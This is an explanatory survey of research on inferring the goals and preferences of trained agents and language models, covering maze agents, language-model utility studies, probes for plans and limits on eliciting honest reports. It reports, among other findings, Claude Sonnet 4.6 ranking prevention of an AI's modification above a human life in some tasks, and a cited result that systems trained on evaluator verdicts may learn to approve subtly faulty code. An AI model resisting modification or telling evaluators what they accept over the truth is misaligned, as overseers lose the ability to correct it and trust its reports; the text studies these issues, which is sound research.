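Suppose a household robot chooses between picking up a cup and a ball, and its owner is home half the time. The robot picks up the cup 90 per cent of the time when the owner is home and 10 per cent of the time when the owner is away. An observer who doesn't record where the owner is sees a 50/50 split and infers that the cup and the ball have equal reward, which is wrong in both contexts.

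If the robot can also take nothing, there may be no single reward that fits. Suppose the owner is now at home 30 per cent of the time. When the owner is home, the robot strongly prefers the cup to the ball and the ball to nothing. When the owner is away, it mildly prefers nothing to the ball and the ball to the cup.

| Choice | Owner at home (per cent) | Owner away (per cent) | Observer's log (per cent) |
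|---|---|---|---|
| Cup rather than ball | 100 | 33 | 53 |
| Ball rather than nothing | 100 | 33 | 53 |
| Cup rather than nothing | 100 | 20 | 44 |

Within each context, one score per option explains the robot's choices. For example, when the owner is away, the scores are 0 for nothing, −0.69 for the ball and −1.39 for the cup. But across the log, the robot usually prefers the cup to the ball, the ball to nothing, and nothing to the cup. No three scores can produce this cycle. A reward that also depends on which other options are available could produce it, but that is the log-policy reward again.

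An observer who fits scores anyway will still get a ranking. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied this problem in *Distributional Preference Learning* for chatbots that learn from human ratings, where the missing context may be who the rater was. They prove that, with unlimited data on every pair, the standard method ranks the options by Borda count, the average probability of winning against the other options. In the robot's log these averages are 51.3 per cent for "nothing", 50 for the ball and 48.7 for the cup. The fitted scores therefore rank "nothing" first and the cup last, and get two of the three pairs wrong.

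The observer also can't tell from the log whether the robot chooses inconsistently or its choices depend consistently on something the log leaves out. Siththaranjan and colleagues treat random error as one more kind of hidden context. Their method estimates a spread of scores for each option instead of a single number, and a wide spread is a sign that something is missing. To find out what it is, the observer has to record likely contexts and repeat the same choice many times in each. If the average choice differs between contexts by more than the random variation between repeats can explain, the preference changes systematically.

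### Maze agents with one or two goals

Brown and Young (2026) ran the most detailed test of whether trained agents have consistent preferences, in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents in random 8-by-8 mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Reaching it gave a reward of 1 and ended the run, and every other step gave a reward of −0.1. The 12 possible goal objects combined three colours with four shapes.

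Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 objects. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy further on a different one of the eight red or black objects, which added 96 agents. The main analysis uses all 108 agents. To test an agent, they placed two objects in a maze and recorded which one it reached first, if either. They used 24 objects, some with a colour or shape that no agent had seen in training, and ran each of the 276 possible pairs 100 times.

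Training gave the agents no reason to have consistent preferences between pairs of objects. An agent that had only learned to reach red crosses could have chosen between a green ring and a black diamond in any way at all. Brown and Young tested for consistency by giving each object a score and assuming that the agent is Boltzmann-rational, so that

P(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score(A) − score(B))))

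Scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's pairs of objects correctly predicted which object the agent reached more often in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This figure is an average over 298 agents, including some that trained with distracting objects in the maze. It excludes pairs in which the agent reached the two objects at rates less than 10 percentage points apart.

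Because each pair appeared in 100 different mazes, the scores describe an agent's average preferences across layouts. Mini and colleagues found that the layout affected where their mouse went, and such an effect would count as noise here. The test mazes also had the same size and rules as the training mazes, and only the objects changed, so the result doesn't show whether the scores would stay the same in a different context. It also doesn't test for history dependence, because the network has no memory.

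### How earlier training affects later goals

Agents trained on one goal and then another kept some preferences from the first. For example, an agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, as well as crosses. Across the two-stage agents, features that appeared only in the first goal scored much higher than they did in agents that had never trained on them.

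When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and limited its preference for the new one. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses came to value red more, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses. The order of the stages could change the agent's final preferences considerably, though Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals had nothing in common.

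They explain these patterns with a method they call latent policy gradients, which replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, w. Each object has a list φ of ten features (four colours and six shapes), each present or absent. The value of the object is v = φ · Sw, where the matrix S sets how quickly the agent learns to value each feature and how far training on one feature affects another. The probability that the agent reaches an object, when the alternative is to reach nothing, is σ(v) = e^v/(1 + e^v). Training on a goal with features φ changes w step by step in the direction

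(1 − τv) σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) Sᵀφ

The parameter τ represents how imperfectly agents learn their goals. The value v stops changing when it reaches 1/τ. The fitted τ is 0.698, so v ends at about 1.4, which gives the agent about an 80 per cent probability of reaching the goal.

In a simplified version, suppose all features start with a value of 0, the agent learns them equally fast, and they don't affect each other. An object's value is then its colour's value plus its shape's value, and each stage of training raises both by the same amount until they add up to 1.4.

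| Training | Red | Blue | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.05 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.7 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.05 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.35 |

In the second row, nothing in the second stage reduces the value of blue or diamonds, so both keep their value. In the third row, red is already worth 0.7 when the second stage begins, so red and the cross each gain half of the remaining 0.7. Reversing the order of the stages swaps the values of the cross and the diamond.

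In the fitted matrix, shapes mostly count for more than colours. The cross is the strongest feature, and black, the colour of the maze walls, is among the weakest. If all values start at 0, the matrix implies that training on red crosses gives a green cross a value of about 0.96 and a red ring a value of about 0.35.

Brown and Young measure the fit using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the observed and predicted frequencies of reaching the first object, the second, or neither.

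| Prediction | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| All three outcomes equally likely | 0.368 |
| Same method, last training stage only | 0.204 |
| Same method, both stages at once | 0.153 |
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 |
| Separate score for each agent and object, fitted to the agent's own test behaviour | 0.092 |

The last row is the best that any model with one score per object could do. Latent policy gradients close about 79 per cent of the gap between the uniform guess and that limit, with 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents instead of 7,152 separate scores. The method also works on kinds of training it was not fitted to. When fitted only to agents with one stage of training, it had a divergence of 0.185 on agents with two stages, compared with 0.378 for the uniform guess.

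Ignoring the first stage makes the predictions much worse, but ignoring the order of the stages makes almost no difference. Brown and Young conclude that order effects are real but account for little of the variation in preferences. They note that they used only one network design, one training algorithm, and one random seed per agent.

### Language models' choices between outcomes

An observer can simply ask a language model to choose. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, showed 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a fall in global poverty, and asked which they would prefer. They put each question several times and in both orders. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x):

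P(x rather than y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, not a potential. If two outcomes differ by 1 in average utility and each has a variance of 0.5, the model chooses the better one 84 per cent of the time.

The fit improved as models became larger. The probability of a circular preference among three outcomes was below 1 per cent for the largest models. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the expected utility of its outcomes, as the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms require.

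Developers would not have wanted some of these preferences. GPT-4o's choices implied that one life in Japan was worth about ten in the United States. Its choices between $1,000 now and a larger sum later fitted a hyperbolic discount curve much better than an exponential one. A reward function with one fixed discount factor implies an exponential curve, so it would describe these choices badly even though the model's rankings are coherent.

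### Wording and order

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the utilities depended on how they asked the questions. They translated the questions into seven languages, added typing errors, rephrased the questions, relabelled the options and put the questions after long software logs. The utilities for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini correlated strongly across all these versions.

The order of the options sometimes mattered. Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o chose whichever came first. But it chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000, in either order. Mazeika and colleagues therefore interpret always picking the first option as indifference and average over the two orders. In the terms used above, they record the order as a context and then deliberately pool over it. This is reasonable in the car example, because the order stops mattering when one option is clearly better.

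Assuming that a model has stable preferences is less reasonable when the order of the options changes its answers. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) found that reordering multiple-choice answers substantially changed the choices of all six models it tested, although rephrasing the prompt mostly had no effect. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, 2025) tested whether surveys of models' cultural values measure the model or reflect the survey's design, and found significant limitations in such surveys. By contrast, *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found that wording moderately affected the values models reported but had little effect on their decisions when they had to act on a given value. The models' value profiles also correlated at 0.954 or more across questionnaire languages.

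Part of the disagreement comes from treating every variation as noise. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, separate the two by splitting each answer into three parts:

answer = value implied by the best-fitting utility function + persistent discrepancy + noise

In one study, six models estimated the preferences of a person described in the prompt, not their own. If a model estimates that the person would pay up to $300 for one flight and $250 for another, it should also estimate that the person would be indifferent between them if the first cost $50 more. For flights, apartments and hotel rooms, the answers to these two kinds of question disagreed persistently and by large amounts, so no single utility function could reproduce them. Averaging repeated answers to the same question reduced the noise but not the discrepancy.

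### The same choice in a different task

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, varied the model's task rather than the wording of the question. They asked five models to make the same choices with no further context, or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The models could use up to 768 tokens to reason before choosing. The researchers collected more than 1.2 million choices.

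In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as life expectancy and how interesting their culture is. For each trait and each pair of tasks, Trhlik and colleagues tested whether the model favoured different countries in the two tasks. This happened in 37 per cent of 300 comparisons. For Llama 3.3 70B, they also varied the wording and the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's output is.

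| What changed | Comparisons with a significant difference | Share (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling temperature | 8 of 150 | 5 |
| Wording | 3 of 30 | 10 |
| Writing task | 22 of 60 | 37 |

At the usual 5 per cent threshold, about 5 per cent of comparisons would differ significantly by chance. The temperature result is therefore what chance alone would produce, but the effect of the writing task is clearly larger. All five models shifted towards countries in the Global South when they wrote a video script, and towards the Global North when the prompt gave no context.

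A second experiment repeated the method of Mazeika and colleagues with 50 outcomes. The broad ranking was stable across tasks (average correlation 0.96) because the ranking for every task put saving lives above receiving money, and receiving money above owing it. The order often changed within narrower groups of outcomes, and 60.8 per cent of outcomes moved significantly between at least two tasks. In Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices, preventing the modification of an AI ranked above preventing one human death in six of seven world regions when the task was a school essay, in two when it was a video script, and in none for the other three tasks.

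Exchange rates between outcomes varied more across tasks. For each pair of outcomes, Trhlik and colleagues divided one utility by the other in each task and compared the largest ratio with the smallest. For the median pair, the largest was 2.47 times the smallest. Some of this must be noise, because the largest of five estimates is always above the smallest, and a ratio becomes unstable when its denominator is close to 0. When the researchers measured the value of human lives against that of a large sum of money, the exchange rate still varied by a factor of about 1.9.

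A reward function over the whole text could still account for these results, because the text includes the prompt, but a reward function over outcomes alone, such as a list of utilities, could not. Trhlik and colleagues leave open why the choices shift. A model may value outcomes differently when it writes a school essay, or it may be predicting what a school essay would argue, much as people write speeches for others without changing their own minds. This difference matters for identifying the model's goal, but not for predicting what it will write.

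### Roles

Telling a model to act as somebody else changes its preferences even more, as one would expect. When Mazeika and colleagues asked a model to answer as various politicians, its utilities as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, but its utilities as Sanders and as Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that models can also drift away from their default assistant persona without being told to, in certain natural conversations.

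Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for a common mechanism behind such changes. They had Gemma 3 27B choose between pairs of tasks, fitted a utility for each task, and trained a linear probe to predict these utilities from the network's activations. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the measured utilities at about 0.87. They then told the model to act as an evil character, whose utilities correlated negatively with those of the default assistant (−0.146). The predictions of the probe trained on the default assistant still correlated positively with the evil character's utilities (0.243).

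That correlation is weak, but a probe that recorded only what the assistant likes would have given one with the wrong sign. Intervening on the network gave a stronger result. Across six personas, the researchers added the probe's direction to the activations for the first task and subtracted it from those for the second. The probability of choosing the first task moved from about 5 per cent at one extreme of the intervention to about 95 per cent at the other. The network therefore seems to reuse part of the same internal signal for "preferred" across personas, while the role determines which tasks receive it. A probe trained on the assistant and used to look for harmful preferences could therefore mislead its user when the role changes.

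### Whether the preferences affect other behaviour

A model's ranking may be stable across many questions but affect its behaviour only when it answers questions of that kind. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. They first confirmed that the models' choices were coherent, with fitted utilities predicting 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average.

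They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won. The model had ranked that outcome highly in one version of the prompt and low in the other. Three other language models judged 8,400 pairs of texts without knowing which outcome each text was written for. They preferred the text written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, with a confidence interval from 48.7 to 53.6, which is indistinguishable from chance.

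When the prompt urged the model to make an effort, the judges preferred its text 76.8 per cent of the time, so the models could produce better work and the judges could recognise it. Models also wrote worse texts when winning would fund something plainly harmful, so consequences could affect their writing. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that a model will work towards the outcomes it chooses. The models might also not have believed in the sponsor, which would explain the main result without revealing much about their preferences, but would fit less well with the result for harmful outcomes.

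### Fitting the trade-offs between values

If preferences change systematically with context, an observer can try to model the change instead of averaging it away. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, did this with a model of polite speech that psychologists had developed for people. In a typical scenario, somebody has baked a cake, the speaker privately gives it between one and five stars, and the language model chooses what the speaker would say from eight options, such as "amazing" or "not amazing". The probability of each remark is proportional to exp(αU), where

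U = ω_inf U_inf + ω_soc U_soc + ω_pre U_pre

The first utility is higher if the listener can infer the speaker's real opinion, and the second if the remark makes the listener feel good. The third is higher if the remark conveys the balance between honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. The parameter φ is that balance, from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure honesty. Each ω is the weight of one utility. The formula has the same structure as the one for shard theory, with weights that may vary with the situation. Fitting it to behaviour is a form of inverse reinforcement learning.

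Murthy and colleagues fitted the parameters to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with different amounts of reasoning. A little reasoning raised φ by about 0.23, and more reasoning did not raise it further. Telling the models to be informative, kind or both shifted the weights in the expected directions in all three families, and the shifts were larger than those the same instructions produce in people. People's φ was 0.49 when they were trying to be informative and 0.37 when they were trying to be kind.

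They also tracked the weights of two smaller open models through training on human or synthetic feedback. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. The starting model had a larger and more lasting effect on the weights than the feedback data or training method, much as the first goal had a lasting effect on the maze agents.

The fitted weights predicted held-out responses with an average squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for random weights. So the weights carry information, but random weights are an easy baseline to beat, and the comparison doesn't show that these three utilities are the right ones. The method would return three weights even for a model that was trading off something else. Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that goals that describe human speakers well may not best describe a language model.

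## What a learned goal is defined over

To fit preferences to an agent's choices, an observer needs a list of the things the agent might care about. Brown and Young wrote that list for their maze agents, and Murthy and colleagues wrote it for their polite speaker. A trained network learns its own concepts for sorting its inputs, and its goal, if it has one, may refer to those concepts instead of the items on the observer's list.

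### Rewards over an agent's own concepts

Suppose a harvesting robot earns 1 for each ripe tomato it picks. Its input s is a camera image, which its network turns into a concept f(s), such as "ripe" or "not ripe". A goal over that concept has the form

R(s) = r(f(s))

where r gives each concept a reward. The function f does the same job as the labelling function of a reward machine, except that the network learns it and nobody writes it down.

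If f depends only on the current state, R is an ordinary Markov reward on images, so a reward function can express such goals over internal concepts. Any reward on states has this form if f returns the state itself. A coarser f groups the images, and all images with the same label get the same reward. If the camera can produce 10,000 images and f sorts them into two groups, an observer who knows f has to learn only two reward values. An observer who doesn't know f also has to find out which images belong together.

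The training images can't determine how a learned goal applies to images that never occurred in training. Suppose that in the training greenhouse every ripe tomato is red and every unripe one is green, and that an inspector's verdict determines the reward. The concepts "ripe", "red" and "judged ripe by the inspector" then fit the training rewards equally well, each with a reward of 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no".

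| Tomato | Seen in training? | Ripe | Red | Inspector would pass it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and ripe | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Green and unripe | Yes | No | No | No |
| Yellow variety, ripe | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Variety that reddens early, unripe | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Robots with these three goals behave identically in the training greenhouse. Among yellow tomatoes, the robot that looks for red picks nothing. The other two still behave alike there, and differ only on the variety that reddens early. A test can only distinguish between concepts that give different answers on the tomatoes tested.

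The number of candidates grows quickly. With two labels and 20 kinds of tomato missing from training, more than a million functions agree on every training image. Most of them are absurd, and training doesn't choose among them at random. In Brown and Young's agents, for example, shapes mostly counted for more than colours. An observer who knew such tendencies for a given network could narrow down f further than the training behaviour alone allows.

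### Concepts that depend on memory

The goal is harder to pin down if f also depends on what the agent remembers. One precise case is a goal about the agent's own beliefs. Molloy (2026), in *POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions*, studies agents that can't see the state directly and keep a belief b, which gives a probability to each possible state. The reward ρ(b, a) for an action a can depend on the belief in any way. It amounts to an ordinary reward r on states only if it is linear in the belief:

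ρ(b, a) = Σ b(x) r(x, a)

where the sum runs over the states x.

Suppose the robot can't tell by sight whether a tomato is ripe, and assigns probability p to it being ripe. One of Molloy's examples rewards an agent for certainty, measured by how far its beliefs are from a uniform distribution. With two possibilities, this reward is 2|p − 0.5|, so it is 1 when the robot is sure either way and 0 when p = 0.5. A reward on the tomato's actual state would have to be 1 for ripe and 1 for unripe to match the two certain cases. Its expected value at p = 0.5 would then be 1, not 0, so no such reward expresses the goal.

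A robot with this goal will squeeze a tomato just to find out whether it is ripe, since a conclusive squeeze raises its reward from 0 to 1. A robot that values only ripeness gains nothing from the squeeze itself, because its expected reward is 0.5 beforehand and then becomes 1 or 0 with equal probability. Engineers use rewards for certainty in sensors that should reduce uncertainty and, with the sign reversed, in systems that should keep others uncertain.

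The goal is history-dependent over tomatoes but Markov over beliefs, because a belief depends on past observations. In Molloy's setting, Bayes' rule determines the belief, so an observer who knows the agent's starting belief, model and observations can calculate its current belief. But a trained network may not update its memory by Bayes' rule, and then the observer doesn't know what to add to the state to make the goal Markov.

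The essay *The Pointers Problem* describes a difficulty specific to goals about the true state, using an idealised agent that stands in for a person. People value many things that they can only infer, such as the happiness of strangers. They want strangers to actually be happy, but their choices can depend only on their estimates. Suppose an AI system asks someone to rank pictures of possible worlds. A world with an atrocity that the picture doesn't show will rank as high as the same world without it, so the system may conclude that the person objects only to atrocities they know about.

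The essay adds that some concepts may not correspond to anything in the world. Someone can value the happiness of ghosts, but if there are no ghosts, it is unclear what would satisfy that goal. The argument assumes only that an agent's goal refers to hidden variables in its own model of the world, so it covers trained agents that have such a model. A robot that wants ripe tomatoes and one that wants to believe its tomatoes are ripe will usually pick the same ones, but only the second would gain from switching on a red lamp that made it overestimate their ripeness.

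### Concepts that change with learning

An agent's concepts may also change while it pursues its goal. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes defining an agent's utility over a model of the environment that the agent has yet to learn. The designer can't know this model in advance, so the definition has to start from descriptions that the agent later matches to objects in its model.

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, asks what happens when an agent replaces a model that its goal refers to. He describes an agent that must keep a region at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If it switches to quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms. One solution is to define the goal over the agent's raw observations, whose possible values stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because designers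 care about the world, and an agent that cares about its inputs may manipulate them.

De Blanc's alternative is to translate the goal. Let U be the utility function over the old model's states, and let φ give, for each state of the new model, a probability distribution over the old states. The utility of a new state is the average of U under φ, written U∘φ. To find φ, a program searches for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that let each model predict the other's movements and observations as well as possible.

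In the worked example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four cells and then discovers that there are five. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. The table shows the best translation from ten runs of the program and the result of applying it to two goals, de Blanc's and a different one.

| Cell in the new model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
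|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching cell in the old model | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about equally | 3 | 4 |
| Utility if the goal was the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility if the goal was the second cell from the left | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The translation leaves the first goal unchanged because the agent can see the right end. It gives the second goal a half-share in the middle cell that the original goal did not include. A different translation method could produce something else.

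De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it is too slow for large models. In a trained network, nobody chooses how the goal is translated. Further learning changes the concepts, and the rest of the network may or may not adapt. Even someone who had identified r and f exactly before that learning would not know the goal after it.

### The form of a goal and its meaning

Two agents can also represent the same goal differently. Abel and Ho separate the form of a goal, which they call its syntax, from the preferences it expresses, which they call its semantics. If the semantics is a ranking of all policies, two goals have the same meaning when their rankings are the same.

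Potential shaping changes a reward function without changing the goal it expresses. Abel and Ho give the example of a marathon runner who sets herself the extra goal of beating yesterday's time. To leave her original goal unchanged, she must also penalize herself for getting slower. Otherwise her best plan is to slow down and speed up again forever.

Rewards in an equivalence class that share a policy ordering have the same meaning but different forms. Identifying the class therefore gives almost no information about which form the agent uses. This is often harmless. A robot that represents "unripe" and assigns it 0 and everything else 1 has the same goal as one that represents "ripe" and assigns it 1 and everything else 0. No experiment on their behaviour could distinguish them.

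The ripe and red robots are a different case, because their goals have the same meaning only in the training greenhouse. Abel and Ho suggest that "eat out less" and "cook at home more" mean roughly the same, but someone who starts skipping dinner can eat out less without cooking at home more. To predict an agent's behavior in new situations, we therefore need to know something about the form of its goal, which the old ranking doesn't contain.

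Psychologists use a similar idea to distinguish goals from habits. They train a rat to find water in a maze and then move the water. If the rat soon stops going to the old place, they take this as evidence that it has a goal, because its behaviour changes when its knowledge does. A rat with only a habit keeps going to the old place. Before the move, the two rats may take the same path.

### Training environments that can't separate two goals

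Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a general result about this kind of ambiguity in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They mainly study how to train an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things its developers can't check. They model an environment as a set of variables that influence one another and can follow different probability distributions. In the tomato example, each greenhouse is one distribution.

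Let U be the training objective and Ũ another utility function. Friedl and colleagues use two definitions:

- The training environment is ambiguous between U and Ũ if both have the same set of optimal policies under every training distribution.
- Ũ diverges substantially from U if there is some distribution under which every policy that is optimal for Ũ does very badly by U.

Their lemma concerns a training method that may produce any agent that is optimal for U under all the training distributions. If the environment is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, the method may produce an agent that competently pursues Ũ in new situations and performs very badly as measured by U.

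The proof uses an agent that is optimal for Ũ under every distribution. Because of the ambiguity, this agent is also optimal for U throughout training, so the method may produce it. But because Ũ diverges from U, the agent does very badly by U under some new distribution.

The lemma depends mostly on the assumption that training is indifferent between all agents that perform perfectly in training. Real training methods favor some of these agents over others. Friedl and colleagues define indifference partly by what the developers know, so the lemma limits what developers can guarantee but doesn't give the probability of a bad outcome. It also covers only agents that are exactly optimal in training, which large networks seldom are.

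In the case of honesty, the two goals are to give true answers and to give answers that the evaluator will accept. If the evaluator never errs in training, the training environment does not distinguish between them. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a system trained on an engineer's verdicts to judge whether code is correct. It may learn to predict the verdicts instead, and then approve code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to find.

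Predictable errors by the evaluator during training make the problem worse. Friedl and colleagues prove, for a broad class of environments, that every optimal agent then follows the evaluator's judgment rather than its own beliefs. Adding the tomatoes that redden before they ripen to the training greenhouse would therefore backfire unless the inspector also got better at judging ripeness. The robot would be rewarded for picking unripe fruit, so the goal of picking ripe fruit would no longer fit the training data.

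The theorems assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so "ripe" means the same to both. Friedl and colleagues leave to future work cases like de Blanc's, in which the agent and its developers use different concepts. They conclude that no training method that depends only on the agent's behaviour can guarantee honesty, and they suggest feedback based on the network's internals as one alternative.

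### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence so far that a trained network contains plans. The paper studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 by 8 grid. The agent is model-free, meaning its designers gave it no simulator of the game to plan with. Its network runs three rounds of computation before each move.

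Bush and colleagues guessed that the network might track, for each square, whether the agent will later step onto it and from which direction, and whether the agent will push a box off it and in which direction. They trained linear probes to predict these facts from the network's activations, using 3,000 games for training and 1,000 for testing. A typical probe read only the 32 activations for one square in one layer. It did much better than a probe that read the board itself, so the network held information about the agent's future moves.

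Together, the decoded arrows usually trace paths from boxes to targets. Making the agent stand still for five steps gave it extra rounds of computation, which made the decoded plans more accurate.

To test whether the agent acts on these plans, the researchers built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. They changed the activations so that the network represented a plan that started along the long route and did not use the short one. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level using the long route. For comparison, they repeated the interventions with directions from untrained probes.

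| Layer changed | Agent's route: trained probe (per cent) | Agent's route: untrained probe | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Results varied widely between untrained probes, so the smallest gap, for box routes in the first layer, is the least certain. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by their consequences and acts on them. The table is strong evidence that the agent acts on its plans. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker and rests mainly on examples, such as one in which the network replaces a blocked route with a longer one.

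When the interventions changed the agent's route, it still got every box onto a target, as one would expect if its goal stayed the same while its plans changed. But several goals would produce these plans. An agent that values each box on a target and one that values only a solved level would both plan to fill all four targets. A level in which one box can never reach a target could distinguish them. The first agent should still place the other three boxes, while the second has no reason to place any.

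### Maps and plans in a language model

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined behavioural tests with probes in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, move through mazes drawn in text. The prompt showed the whole maze and asked for the shortest route to a goal square, one move at a time. The model did ten runs in each of 300 mazes, which ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells.

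The model made fewer optimal moves in larger mazes and mazes with more walls. Rotating or mirroring a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This suggests the model was responding to the task and was not just biased toward a particular direction or corner.

Objects that looked like goals did affect the model's behaviour. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When there was no door and the key was useless, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In mazes with two equally short routes, one with a useless key, it picked up the key 67.3 per cent of the time.

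Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games. Their prompt also explained how keys open doors, which might have been enough to cause the behavior. Either way, the prompt's goal plus a small reward for keys would describe these runs better than the prompt's goal alone, and an observer would discover that reward only by putting useless keys in the maze.

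The researchers then looked for a map of the maze in the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before it began to reason. For each cell, a probe predicted whether it held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. A small neural network classified about 70 per cent of cells correctly. In the 11 by 11 mazes it reached 75.7 per cent, compared with 39.1 per cent for a linear probe. The network's top predictions for the positions of the agent and the goal were less than two steps off on average, even in the largest mazes.

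If the decoded map shows what the model believes, the model's mistakes should make sense on it. Of the moves that were wrong in the true maze, 57.9 per cent were optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from an imprecise picture of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. In an open maze with the goal up and to the right, two of the four moves are optimal, so even random moves would often fit the map. Conversely, 61 to 87 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the map were right in the true maze, depending on the maze's size. Overall, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were optimal on the map and about 87 per cent in the true maze, so the true maze predicted the moves better than the map did.

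Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves at once. It got the first move right 41.5 per cent of the time from activations before reasoning and 66.5 per cent from activations after it. Before reasoning, it got the first five moves all right 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for random guesses. The accuracy of the map decoded from activations fell from 75 per cent before reasoning to 60 per cent after it. The model may represent less of the maze once it has chosen its next move.

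Changing the activations in one layer changed what the Sokoban agent did, but it didn't change what the model did in Arghal and colleagues' maze experiment. They replaced the activations in one of three layers with those from a maze in which the agent or the goal was elsewhere, and the model's move stayed the same in all 456 attempts. Replacing the activations in all layers at once always changed the move, but doing so for the part of the text that shows the maze is close to showing the model a different maze. The probes found information that the model had, but the experiment couldn't show where, or whether, the model used it.

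*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of networks, notes that researchers can show that a mechanism contributes to a behaviour without being able to control that behaviour reliably. An edit that works in one model may also fail in another.

### From a decoded concept to a goal

A network can represent a goal that isn't its own. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a network that learned, without subgoal labels, to predict the behaviour of agents pursuing a series of subgoals. Linear probes could read the current subgoal from its activations, with accuracy rising from 30 to about 50 per cent around the middle of the network. These subgoals belonged to the agents in the data, and the network represented them because they helped it predict what came next. A language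 model that reads about a thief can represent the thief's goal in the same way. To show that a decoded goal is the network's own, researchers have to show that it guides the network's choices, as Bush and colleagues did for plans.

Ambiguity in the training data also affects probes. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for "ripe" on images from the training greenhouse. Every ripe tomato there is red, so a probe that detects redness will score perfectly. As with the robot, the researcher would need to test the probe on a ripe yellow tomato to learn whether it detects ripeness or only redness.

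Even when researchers can examine every part of a network, more than one explanation of how it works may fit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is on, and kept the networks small enough to search exhaustively. They found several parts of the same network that each reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and several interpretations of each part. Different algorithms also passed a strict test in which the researchers changed a step of the algorithm and the matching activations, then checked that the outputs still agreed. They suggest that an explanation may not have to be unique if it is good enough for prediction and control.

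By that standard, examining an agent's internals can still settle questions that its behaviour in training leaves open. Suppose the tomato robot also has a sensor for firmness. A researcher could combine the activations for the image of a red tomato with those for the firmness of an unripe one, which never occur together in the training greenhouse. If the robot still picks the tomato, it is probably going by colour. The same experiment would not distinguish a goal of picking ripe tomatoes from a goal of picking tomatoes the inspector would pass, if the inspector also judges by colour and firmness.
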